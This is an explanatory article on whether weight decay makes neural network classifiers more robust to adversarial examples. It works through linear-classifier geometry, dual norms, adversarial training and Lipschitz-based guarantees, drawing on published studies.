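# Does weight regularization make neural networks more robust to adversarial examples by smoothing predictions and separating class clusters?

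## What exactly is the claim?

A very small, carefully chosen change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it, often with high confidence, even though the network classified the original correctly. Researchers call the altered image an *adversarial example*, and they call a network *robust* if it resists such changes. *Weight decay* is a standard training technique that keeps a network's weights, the numbers it learns, small. Its main purpose is to stop the network from memorising chance details of its training data. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether it also protects against adversarial examples. One argument that it does is that small weights make predictions change more gradually, each class then forms a tighter cluster with more empty space around it, and an attacker therefore has to change an image more to move it into another class.

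### Classifiers, features and boundaries

An image enters a network as a list of numbers, one per pixel. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one of a fixed set of classes, here the digits 0 to 9. A neural network builds this function out of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, the *weights*, adds an offset, and usually applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does on labelled examples, and the training program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

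The *features* of an image are the list of numbers that the network computes just before its last layer. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 of them. The last layer turns the features into one score per class, the *logit*. Park, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness*, write the logit of class $c$ as

$$y_c = w_c \cdot f + b_c$$

where $f$ is the feature vector, $w_c$ is the last layer's weight vector for that class and $b_c$ is an offset. The class with the highest logit wins. A further formula, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The *logit margin* is the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

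The *decision boundary* is the set of points where the top two logits tie. It separates images in pixel space and feature vectors in feature space, and much of the argument about weight decay depends on distinguishing the two. In feature space, the features of all images of one class form a cloud, the *class cluster*. The *feature gap* is the distance in feature space from an example to the boundary or to another cluster, but an attacker can change only the pixels.

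### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered a varied set of photographs so slightly that the changes were hard to see, and AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled all of them as ostriches. The definition has changed little since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input made by applying a small, well-crafted change to a real input to cause a wrong output.

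Whether a change to an image counts as small depends on how it is measured, and two norms are in common use. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Adding 0.25 to one pixel of an MNIST digit gives a change of 0.25 in both norms. Adding 0.25 to all 784 pixels still gives an L∞ norm of 0.25, but the L2 norm rises to 0.25 × √784 = 7. A result in one norm therefore does not automatically carry over to the other. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) chose L∞, arguing that digital images often store only 8 bits per pixel, so a classifier should not react to changes too small for the format to record.

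The *adversarial distance* of an image $x$ is the size of the smallest change, in a stated norm, that alters the predicted class. To find it, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the perturbation $r$ with the smallest L2 norm such that the network assigns $x + r$ to a chosen wrong class and every pixel of $x + r$ stays between 0 and 1. Solving this optimisation problem exactly is hard for a deep network, so they approximated the solution, as practical attacks generally do. A successful attack therefore proves that the adversarial distance is no larger than the change it made, but we learn very little when an attack fails.

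Adversarial changes are worst-case changes, and random noise is a poor substitute for them. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, people could hardly read them, yet a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues supplied a much cheaper attack, the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). The attacker works out, for each pixel, whether making it brighter would raise or lower the loss, and then shifts every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

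$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

One gradient computation is enough to make an adversarial example. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a deep maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats that step. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) describes the attack as taking many small steps, recomputing the gradient each time and pulling the image back whenever it goes beyond the permitted distance from the original. A widely used version starts at a random point within that distance. PGD can follow a curved loss surface, whereas FGSM takes a single straight step, so FGSM alone is an easy test for a defence. *Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack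 and perturbation size.

*Adversarial training* moves the attack inside the training loop. At each step the program attacks the current examples afresh and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions. Silva and Najafirad pose it as a minimum over weights $\theta$ of a maximum over perturbations, averaged over the training data. With $n$ training examples and a perturbation $\delta_i$ of size at most $\varepsilon$ for each:

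$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \; \mathrm{loss}_\theta(x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training cut the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. It doesn't guarantee robustness, because training uses a particular attack to approximate the worst-case perturbation, and a better attack may still succeed.

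### The penalty

Weight decay leaves the data alone and adds a cost for large weights to the loss, usually $\lambda\|w\|^2$: the sum of all the squared weights, times a strength $\lambda$ that the experimenter picks. Under plain gradient descent this amounts to shrinking each weight by a small fraction at every step. Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, write the shrinkage as

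$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\lambda W$$

with $\eta$ the step size. (The factor of 2 from differentiating the square disappears into $\lambda$.) With a small $\lambda$ the weights grow more or less freely; with a large one they stay small, and the network may fit even its training examples less closely. The usual purpose is to prevent *overfitting*, in which a network fits quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

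Many papers call this penalty "L2 regularization", which refers to the L2 norm of the weights and is unrelated to the L2 norm of a perturbation, computed over pixels. Values of $\lambda$ are hard to compare between papers. For instance, Szegedy and colleagues divided the sum of squares by the number of units in the layer, so their $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ gives a weaker penalty than the same value would give in the formula above.

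### The chain

The reasoning from small weights to robustness has three links, and a researcher can test each one separately.

1. *Smoothness.* More weight decay makes the network's outputs change less for a given change in the input.
2. *Clustering.* More weight decay makes each class cluster denser and moves the clusters further apart.
3. *Distance.* Wider gaps between clusters mean larger adversarial distances.

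"Smoother" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean that the network has a smaller *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. It can also mean that the network spreads probability over several classes instead of putting nearly all of it on one. Weight decay could easily smooth the probabilities without making the network more robust. For example, dividing every logit by ten flattens the probabilities and reduces the Lipschitz constant of the logits tenfold, but doesn't move the decision boundary. Smoothness helps only if the logit margin does not shrink along with the Lipschitz constant.

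The clustering link has a similar problem, because halving every feature vector halves both the width of each cluster and the distance between clusters. Separation therefore depends on the spread within a class relative to the distance between classes.

In the distance link, the gap is measured in feature space but the adversarial distance is measured in pixel space, and most of the network lies between the two. Suppose an example's features lie 10 units from the boundary. If the layers before the last can stretch a change in the pixels at most fivefold, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 2. If they can stretch it a hundredfold, 0.1 might be enough. A wide gap therefore protects an image only if the stretching is also limited, so the three links are less independent than a numbered list suggests.

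Another claim is end-to-end: networks trained with more weight decay are harder to fool, regardless of the mechanism. To test it, one trains the same network with several values of $\lambda$ and attacks each version, without examining the features. Szegedy and colleagues published a small comparison of this kind in 2013, using linear classifiers on MNIST. They measured the average per-pixel distortion that brought accuracy on the training images down to zero.

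| Weight decay λ | Distortion needed | Ordinary test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.062 | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 20% |

Stronger decay did go with larger perturbations being needed to fool the classifier, but ordinary accuracy fell sharply. The clustering link cannot explain this gain in robustness, because a linear classifier has no learned features. Its clusters are clusters of raw images, and a penalty on the weights cannot make those denser or move them apart. The end-to-end claim can therefore be true where the clustering link is false. The same may happen in a deep network if weight decay shifts the boundary to a better place, or reduces the stretching, while the clusters stay as they were. The end-to-end claim can also be true if the distance link is false, since smoothness might improve robustness even if wide gaps between clusters do not.

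In practice, a network can become smoother without its classes becoming better separated. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) studied networks trained to keep their answers under small perturbations. In most layers, the features of these networks changed more smoothly, but the examples ended up concentrated around the decision boundaries, with less confident predictions. The networks were robust without the well-separated clusters that the claim describes, though this resulted from training for robustness, not from weight decay.

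So finding that a network with high weight decay is robust does not confirm the chain. Showing that all three links hold would not fully settle the end-to-end claim either, because the penalty might also reduce robustness in another way, for example by shrinking logit margins faster than it smooths the function.

### Where the parts come from

The oldest part of the claim is the suspicion that adversarial examples are a form of overfitting, so the standard remedies for overfitting should help. Goodfellow and colleagues recall that early speculation blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps together with too little regularization. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported evidence against a simple version of this idea in the founding paper. They trained two networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested the second on adversarial examples made for the first. At a distortion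 of 0.1, the second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Errors specific to one training set should not transfer this well, and they concluded that adversarial examples are "not just the results of overfitting".

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to linearity. If a linear score has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, then shifting every input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. In an image with thousands of pixels, shifts too small to see can add up to a large change in the score. On this view, a network can be vulnerable even when it has been fitted well, and they reported that generic regularizers such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, gave no significant protection. Weight decay could still help by reducing $m$, but by less than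 the formula suggests, because smaller weights also shrink the useful part of the score.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, revived overfitting as an explanation for adversarial examples. They argue that the strongest adversarial examples appear when a boundary tilts to fit a few hard-to-fit training points and so lies close to all the others. Regularization can prevent the tilt, although they found that an L2 penalty did so only when the classifier worked directly on pixel values. Their 2018 article comes closest to being a source for the whole claim. It begins with two high-dimensional clusters separated by a hyperplane (a flat boundary) and relates the hyperplane's angle to the amount of weight decay. These clusters are made of images, though, so weight decay turns the hyperplane without moving the clusters.

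The idea of changing the clusters themselves came from people designing defences. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, argued that adversarial examples exist mainly because different classes lie too close together in feature space. They added a loss term that pulls each example towards the centre of its own class and away from other classes. Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, generalised this and similar work into the hypothesis that compact, well-separated classes improve robustness, but left much of the testing to others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* (2020) gives a geometric reason, which is that such classes put more distance between an example and the decision boundary.

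None of these three defences relies on weight decay to produce the clusters. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020) comes closer because it penalises weights, but only those of the last layer, and it does so to spread the class directions evenly, not to make the weights small. Park and colleagues found that regularization tightens feature clusters, but they studied label smoothing, Mixup and CutMix, which soften the training labels and do not penalise large weights.

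The full chain combines claims from different papers. Tanay and Griffin connect weight decay to larger adversarial distances, but not through denser clusters. Mustafa and colleagues do connect denser clusters to robustness, without relying on weight decay. The step from weight decay to denser clusters has the least support in either body of work.

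## Why does weight decay help a linear classifier?

Weight decay can make a linear classifier harder to fool by changing the angle at which the decision boundary passes between the class clusters, without moving the clusters themselves.

### Scores and distances

Take a classifier with two classes and a single score,

$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

which assigns an image to one class if the score is positive and to the other if it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where $s(x) = 0$, and the weight vector $w$ points straight out of it. If an attacker moves the image a distance $t$ directly towards the boundary, the score changes by $t\|w\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the L2 norm of the weights. The attacker therefore has to travel $|s(x)|/\|w\|$ to reach the boundary. Writing $d(x)$ for this distance, with the same sign as the score, gives

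$$s(x) = \|w\| \, d(x)$$

Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten makes every score and $\|w\|$ ten times larger, so each point's distance from the boundary stays the same. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, conclude that there is no reason in advance to expect small weights to generalise better. Shrinking $w$ and $b$ together after training changes neither the boundary nor the distances, so weight decay can help a linear classifier only by leading training to a different boundary.

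### What small weights do to the loss

Label the two classes $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The product $y\,d(x)$ is then the distance to the boundary for a correctly classified image, and minus that distance for a misclassified one. Two loss functions are standard for linear classifiers. A *support vector machine* (SVM) uses the hinge loss, $\max(1 - z, 0)$, and *logistic regression* uses the softplus loss, $\ln(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z = y\,s(x)$ in both cases. Since $s(x) = \|w\|\,d(x)$, the loss on an image is

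$$f\big(\|w\| \times y\,d(x)\big)$$

The norm of the weights therefore sets the scale on which the loss measures distance. Here is the hinge loss for three images, two of them on the correct side of the boundary:

| Signed distance $y\,d(x)$ | Loss when ‖w‖ = 10 | Loss when ‖w‖ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| −0.2 | 3 | 1.02 |

With large weights, only the misclassified image contributes to the loss. The boundary could move to within 0.1 of the first image, and the loss on that image would still be zero. Training can therefore remove nearly all the margin of the correctly classified images to fix one mistake. With small weights, all three images contribute, and each unit of distance gained by any image lowers the loss by 0.1.

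Tanay and Griffin showed that as $\|w\|$ grows, minimising the hinge or softplus loss becomes equivalent to minimising the average distance by which images lie on the wrong side of the boundary. As $\|w\|$ shrinks towards zero, it becomes equivalent to maximising the average of $y\,d(x)$ over the whole training set, where misclassified images contribute negative values. They call this average the adversarial distance of the classifier, as distinct from the adversarial distance of a single image.

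When the coefficient $\lambda$ in the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ is small, training mainly reduces the classifier's errors. Increasing $\lambda$ makes training push the boundary farther from the bulk of both classes.

### The tilting angle

The average distance has a simple geometric form. Suppose both classes have the same number of training images, and let $i$ and $j$ be their *centroids*, the mean images of the negative and the positive class. Write $\hat{w} = w/\|w\|$ for the direction of the weights and $b' = b/\|w\|$ for the rescaled offset. The average of $y\,d(x)$ is $\hat{w}\cdot j + b'$ over the positive class and $-(\hat{w}\cdot i + b')$ over the negative class. Averaging the two removes the offset:

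$$d_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{w}\cdot(j - i) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|j - i\|\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the *tilting angle*, the angle between $w$ and the line joining the two centroids. The training data fix the distance between the centroids, so only $\theta$ can change. The average distance is greatest at $\theta = 0$, when the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centroids, and it falls to zero as $\theta$ approaches 90 degrees.

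Suppose the centroids are at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and the boundary passes through the origin. Half the distance between the centroids is then 1.

- With $w = (1, 0)$ the angle is zero and the average distance is 1.
- With $w = (1, 7)$ the cosine is $1/\sqrt{50}$ and the average distance is about 0.14.
- With $w = (10, 70)$ the weights are ten times larger, but the direction is the same, so the average distance is still 0.14.

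The clusters are in the same place in all three cases. The second classifier is about seven times easier to fool than the first only because its boundary has turned by 82 degrees. An attacker who wants a mistake as confident as the original prediction has to move the image twice its distance from the boundary, to its mirror image on the other side, where the score is the same size with the opposite sign. Against $w = (1, 7)$, that is still only 0.28 for an image at a centroid.

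The squared norm of $(1, 7)$ is 50, compared with 1 for $(1, 0)$, and both vectors give the centroids the same scores of ±1. The second weight adds 49 to the squared norm without separating the centroids any better, so under a penalty it is worth having only if it repairs errors elsewhere. Tanay and Griffin illustrate this with a training set that contains one noisy point, and the same thing is easy to work out with numbers. Put all the training images at the two centroids except for one odd image of the positive class at $(-0.4, 0.2)$. If the classes are large, one image barely moves the centroid. Hold the first weight at 1 and the offset at 0, and choose the second weight to minimise the summed hinge loss plus $\lambda\|w\|^2$:

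| Weight decay λ | Second weight | Score of the odd image | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 1.0 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.2 (wrong) | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.1 | −0.38 (wrong) | 1.00 |

Even in this tiny example, making the classifier more robust lowers its training accuracy somewhat. With weak decay, it labels every training image correctly but is easy to fool. Strong decay makes the typical image seven times harder to attack, but the classifier then mislabels an occasional training image.

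The formula for $d_{\text{adv}}$ does not contain the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin therefore argue, against Goodfellow and colleagues, that a boundary close to the data produces adversarial examples whatever the dimension. Megyeri, Hegedűs and Jelasity, in *Adversarial Robustness of Linear Models*, give a reason why the dimension may matter. In $n$ dimensions, the best flat boundary through the origin is $\sqrt{n}$ away from the point $(1, 1, \ldots, 1)$, but they proved that a random one is, on average, within a roughly constant distance of it. For a 28 × 28 image, that means a distance of about 1 instead of 28. Training usually starts from random weights, so the initial boundary is almost fully tilted. The two accounts are compatible, because more pixels give the boundary more directions in which to tilt.

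### Handwritten digits

Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on real images by training SVMs to separate every pair of MNIST digits, using 3,000 training images per class. They trained 81 classifiers for each pair, with $\lambda$ from $10^{-1}$ to $10^7$. At high $\lambda$, the boundary was parallel to that of the *nearest centroid classifier*, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean image, and the average distance from the images to the boundary was greatest. As $\lambda$ fell, the boundary tilted into directions in which the images vary little and fitted the training data better. Eventually it overfitted a small number of difficult images, and the average distance became very small. The size of these effects depended on the pair, and 7 and 9 were much harder to separate than 0 and 1.

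Low training error and large average distance conflicted throughout. Training error was lowest at small $\lambda$, average distance was greatest at large $\lambda$, and error on new images was lowest somewhere in between. Up to that point, more weight decay improves both robustness and accuracy on new images. Beyond it, more weight decay still increases the distance but reduces accuracy. The linear classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues fit this pattern.

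At the highest regularization levels, average distance is a misleading measure of robustness. The offset cancels out of the formula, so sliding the boundary sideways doesn't change the average. In the example with centroids at $(\pm 1, 0)$, if the boundary of $w = (1, 0)$ moves to the line where the first coordinate equals 3, the negative class is 4 units inside its own side and the whole positive class is 2 units on the wrong side. The average is still 1, but half the images are misclassified. Tanay and Griffin acknowledge that SVMs position the boundary badly and make very many errors when regularization is very high, as with 1 versus 8 at $\lambda = 10^7$. Their results are good evidence that weight decay controls the angle, but weaker evidence about how many images are still classified correctly after an attack.

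Megyeri and colleagues found the same conflict with logistic regression on the digits 3 and 7. They rescaled the images to sizes between 10 × 10 and 36 × 36 pixels. At every size, the largest penalty was best for distance, while accuracy tended to fall as the penalty grew. They also found that distance converges much more slowly than accuracy during training. Choosing $\lambda$ or when to stop training based only on accuracy therefore tends to produce a fragile classifier.

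The same test on artificial data used two wide, round clusters with no noisy examples. There was little to overfit, and the optimiser almost always found the best values for both distance and accuracy. The exceptions came in high dimensions with little or no penalty, where the loss became so flat that training had difficulty reaching the best boundary. This suggests that weight decay has a second benefit even when there are no odd images to ignore. Small weights keep the correctly classified examples contributing to the loss, so training continues to improve the angle after accuracy has stopped rising.

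Galloway and colleagues measured errors under attack instead of average distance. They revisited an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues in which a logistic regression model separated 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% but misclassified 99% of them after an FGSM attack with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. FGSM is the strongest possible L∞ attack on a linear classifier, so no other L∞ attack of the same size would produce a higher error. With an L2 penalty, Galloway and colleagues reduced the error under attack to 59%, but the error on unaltered images rose to 4%.

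Weight decay was not the only cause of the 40-point improvement. Galloway and colleagues started training from an "expert" set of weights, made by subtracting the average 7 from the average 3. These are the weights of a classifier with a tilting angle of zero, and they gave a 39-point improvement before any training, with an ordinary error of about 5.2%. Fine-tuning with the penalty mostly recovered some ordinary accuracy while preserving the robustness. A better test of the penalty is the model they trained from random weights with $\lambda = 3.25$. Its ordinary error was again about 4%, and its error under attack was 64%. Weight decay alone therefore achieved most of the improvement, at least relative to a baseline from a different paper with its own training set-up.

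An error of 59% is still worse than tossing a coin, but the attack is severe, shifting every pixel by up to a quarter of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that people could read such images without difficulty. Galloway and colleagues found some of theirs ambiguous even to people, because attacking their model made a faint average 3 appear in the 7s and a faint average 7 appear in the 3s. These descriptions can both be right, because the worst perturbation of a linear classifier follows its weights, and the two models' weights look very different. If fooling a classifier requires drawing part of another digit, the classifier has learned something closer to what distinguishes the digits.

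### The penalty as protection against a worst case

These experiments rely on the idea that a norm penalty guards against disturbances of the data. For SVMs, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2009), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact version of this. Imagine an adversary who shifts the $m$ training examples by $\delta_1, \ldots, \delta_m$ so as to make the total hinge loss as large as possible, with a limit $c$ on the summed length of all the shifts. The classifier that does best against this adversary solves

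$$\min_{w,b} \; \max_{\sum_i \|\delta_i\| \le c} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(1 - y_i(w\cdot(x_i - \delta_i) + b),\, 0\big)$$

With lengths in the L2 norm, the theorem makes this problem equivalent to an ordinary SVM with a norm penalty and no adversary:

$$\min_{w,b} \; c\,\|w\| + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\big(1 - y_i(w\cdot x_i + b),\, 0\big)$$

The proof assumes that no flat boundary separates the training data perfectly, so every boundary leaves at least one example on the wrong side. That example's hinge loss is already positive, and it rises by one for every unit that its score moves in the wrong direction. If the adversary uses the whole budget $c$ on this example, the score moves by $c\|w\|$ and the total loss rises by the same amount. No other way of dividing the budget raises the loss more, because no example's hinge loss can rise faster than this. The largest possible increase in total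 loss is therefore always exactly $c\|w\|$, which is the penalty.

If a boundary does separate the data, the penalised loss is only an upper limit on the worst case. The theorem applies to the hinge loss and the plain norm $\|w\|$, whereas weight decay uses the squared norm. This last difference is minor because, as Xu and colleagues note, the two forms have the same solutions once $c$ is adjusted.

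A more serious restriction is that all the training examples share one budget. With 6,000 training images and $c = 60$, the adversary can move each image by 0.01 on average, or move one image by 60 and leave the rest alone. The usual attacker can alter every image by the full amount. Xu and colleagues note that covering shifts of size $c$ on all $m$ examples at once could require a penalty coefficient as large as $mc$, which they consider far too cautious. The theorem also covers only shifts of the training examples, so it does not guarantee a minimum adversarial distance for any new image. It explains why a norm penalty tends to produce robust linear classifiers, but it does not make weight decay equivalent to adversarial training.

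Xu and colleagues extended their result to SVMs that first map the data into another feature space, and argued that robustness there carries over to the original inputs. The wider claim about weight decay needs a similar step, from feature space to pixel space. But *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"* (Forghani and Sadoghi, 2013) gives a counterexample to Xu and colleagues' theorem relating the two spaces. The result for linear classifiers on raw inputs doesn't depend on that theorem.

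### Matching the penalty to the attack

The theorem holds for other norms too, but the norm in the penalty and the norm that limits the adversary are generally different. They form a pair of *dual norms*. Suppose an attacker can choose any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le 1$ in some norm. The dual norm of the weights is the largest change in score that this attacker can cause:

$$\|w\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w\cdot\delta$$

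The adversarial distance of an image in the attacker's norm is therefore $|s(x)|/\|w\|_*$. For an L2 attacker, the best perturbation points along $w$, and the dual norm is also the L2 norm. An L∞ attacker can shift every pixel by the full amount. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses Hölder's inequality to show that this attacker does the most damage by matching the sign of each weight. The score then changes by the size of the shift times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual norm is the L1 norm. An L1 attacker, who has a limit on the sum of all pixel changes, does the most damage by changing only the pixel with the largest absolute weight, so the dual norm is the L∞ norm.

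Compare two classifiers of 784-pixel images. The "even" one has 784 weights of 1/28 each, and the "sparse" one has a single weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of exactly 1, so ordinary weight decay charges the same for each. Suppose both give some image a score of 1, and ignore the limits on pixel values:

| Attack | Norm of the weights that matters | Distance, even weights | Distance, sparse weights |
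|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | L1 | 0.036 | 1 |
| L2 | L2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | L∞ | 28 | 1 |

Against an L∞ attack, the sparse classifier is 28 times more robust. An L1 penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, so it would favour this classifier. Against an L1 attack, however, the sparse classifier is less robust. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) similarly reports that, for linear classifiers, optimising robustness to L∞ attacks leads to sparse weights, while dense weights can be nearly optimal for L2 attacks under some assumptions about the data.

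So ordinary weight decay is the natural penalty for L2 attacks, and the FGSM test on 3s and 7s put it at a disadvantage. When Galloway and colleagues trained from random weights with an L1 penalty of the same strength, the error under FGSM was 43%, compared with 64% for the L2 penalty. A stronger L1 penalty, with $\lambda = 32$, reduced the error to 25%.

*On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) tested the opposite case with spam and malicious PDF files. A spammer wants to change as few words as possible, and a malware author can easily add keywords to a PDF but cannot remove them without risking damage to the file. Both attacks are close to L1 attacks, for which theory recommends an L∞ penalty. Demontis and colleagues trained SVMs with several penalties and let a simulated attacker modify more and more features. The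 SVM with the L∞ penalty was the most robust. This penalty limits the largest weight, so the classifier relies on many features and the attacker has to change many of them.

The same logic applies to accuracy on attacked images that the classifier did not see in training. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) discusses the argument for a dual-norm penalty in terms of bounds on error for such images. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) finds that when training data are scarce, the choice of norm matters more as the attack grows stronger.

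A penalty matched to one attack can leave a classifier weak against another. Galloway and colleagues found that a classifier with a strong L1 penalty relied on a few pixels with large weights. An attacker could reduce its accuracy to chance by setting a small number of those pixels to full brightness. They preferred the L2 penalty, despite its worse FGSM result, because accuracy with it declined gradually under both kinds of attack.

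### Inside or outside the loss

Adversarial training of a linear classifier also produces a norm term, but in a different position. Take logistic regression under an L∞ attack of size $\varepsilon$. The worst perturbation lowers $y\,s(x)$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the L1 norm of the weights, so training on attacked images means minimising the average of

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(y\,s(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

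With an L1 penalty, one minimises the average of

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-y\,s(x)}\big) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

Adversarial training puts the norm term inside the softplus loss, while L1 weight decay adds it outside. When an image is still classified correctly by a wide margin after the attack, the softplus loss is nearly flat, so the norm term inside it has almost no effect on the weights. If $y\,s(x) - \varepsilon\|w\|_1 = 5$, for example, the norm term's effect on the weights for that image is less than 1% of its maximum. L1 weight decay keeps shrinking the weights with the same strength however wide the margins are. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regarded it as more pessimistic than adversarial training.

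Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, put limits on the gap. For a linear classifier with the softplus loss, let $R(w)$ be the ordinary loss and $E(w)$ the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. With the dual norm $\|w\|_*$ of whichever attack is in use, they proved that

$$R(w) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,E(w)\,\|w\|_* \;\le\; \text{adversarial loss} \;\le\; R(w) + \varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

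The upper limit holds because the softplus loss rises by at most one unit for each unit of lost score, and the lower limit holds because it rises by at least half a unit on images the classifier already gets wrong. For a classifier with an error of 4%, the lower limit is only 2% of the upper limit. A dual-norm penalty of strength $\varepsilon$ is therefore a safe substitute for adversarial training, but it may be much harsher than necessary on a classifier that makes few mistakes.

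Galloway and colleagues compare adversarial training and weight decay geometrically. Under an L2 attack the loss on an image becomes $f\big(\|w\|(y\,d(x) - \varepsilon)\big)$, so adversarial training subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every signed distance, whereas weight decay changes the scale of the distances. An attack of size 0.3 turns signed distances of 2, 0.5 and −0.2 into 1.7, 0.2 and −0.5, which forces a wider margin. An attack of size 3 puts all three images on the wrong side, leaving the classifier no correctly classified data to learn from. When they raised $\varepsilon$ to 0.5 on the digits, training became unstable and failed. Strong weight decay causes underfitting, but it doesn't make training fail in this way.

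They also dispute that the norm term inside the loss eventually stops having an effect. This would happen only if the model made confident, correct predictions on attacked images, which is possible only if $\varepsilon$ is small. For most of training in their runs with $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the loss was in its steep, nearly linear region, where a norm term inside the loss acts just like one outside it.

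Even so, adversarial training was clearly better against the attack used in training. Both models classified about 96% of unaltered digits correctly, but under FGSM the adversarially trained model had an error of 29%, compared with 59% for the weight decay model. Galloway and colleagues base their argument for weight decay on attacks left out of training. Changing about 20 well-chosen pixels reduced the adversarially trained model to chance accuracy, while the model with L2 weight decay resisted that attack reasonably well.

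## Does weight decay make a deep network smoother?

In a deep network without normalization layers, weight decay usually makes the logits respond less to a given change in the image. It usually also shrinks the logits, and the two effects can cancel. Many modern networks have normalization layers, and in those networks the size of most weights has no direct effect on how strongly the network responds to its input.

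### Three kinds of smoothness

"Smooth" can mean that a network's predicted probabilities are less extreme, or that the function from pixels to logits has a small Lipschitz constant. The loss can also be smooth, or *flat*, meaning that small changes to the weights barely raise it on the same images.

Only the Lipschitz constant bears directly on adversarial distance, and only in combination with the logit margin. Softer probabilities don't necessarily move the decision boundary, and flatness concerns changes to the weights, while an attacker changes only the images.

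### From a Lipschitz constant to a guaranteed distance

Write $z_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$. Suppose the network correctly predicts $c$. To make it predict class $j$ instead, an attacker has to bring the difference $z_c - z_j$ down to zero. If this difference has Lipschitz constant $K_j$, a perturbation $\delta$ can lower it by at most $K_j\|\delta\|$. No perturbation smaller than $(z_c(x) - z_j(x))/K_j$ can therefore succeed. Taking the easiest rival class gives

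$$\text{adversarial distance} \;\ge\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{z_c(x) - z_j(x)}{K_j}$$

For example, if the logit margin is 6 and the constant is 12 for every rival class, no perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.5 can change the network's prediction. This formula gives a lower limit on the adversarial distance that holds against every attack, whereas an attack gives an upper limit.

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a sharper version in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. They follow the logit difference along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$. The total drop is the sum of many small drops, each no larger than the length of the step times the size of the gradient there. They therefore need only the largest gradient within some radius $R$ of the image. The gradient may be larger outside that radius, so the guarantee can't exceed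 $R$, and they choose the $R$ that gives the largest guarantee. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, and the guarantee equals the exact adversarial distance.

Their use of a local Lipschitz constant makes sense because a network can be robust without a small global one. An ideal robust classifier would give nearly constant outputs over large regions and switch sharply between them. The sharp transitions would make its global constant enormous, even though most images would lie far from any transition. A small global constant is still one way to make a network robust, provided the margins stay large.

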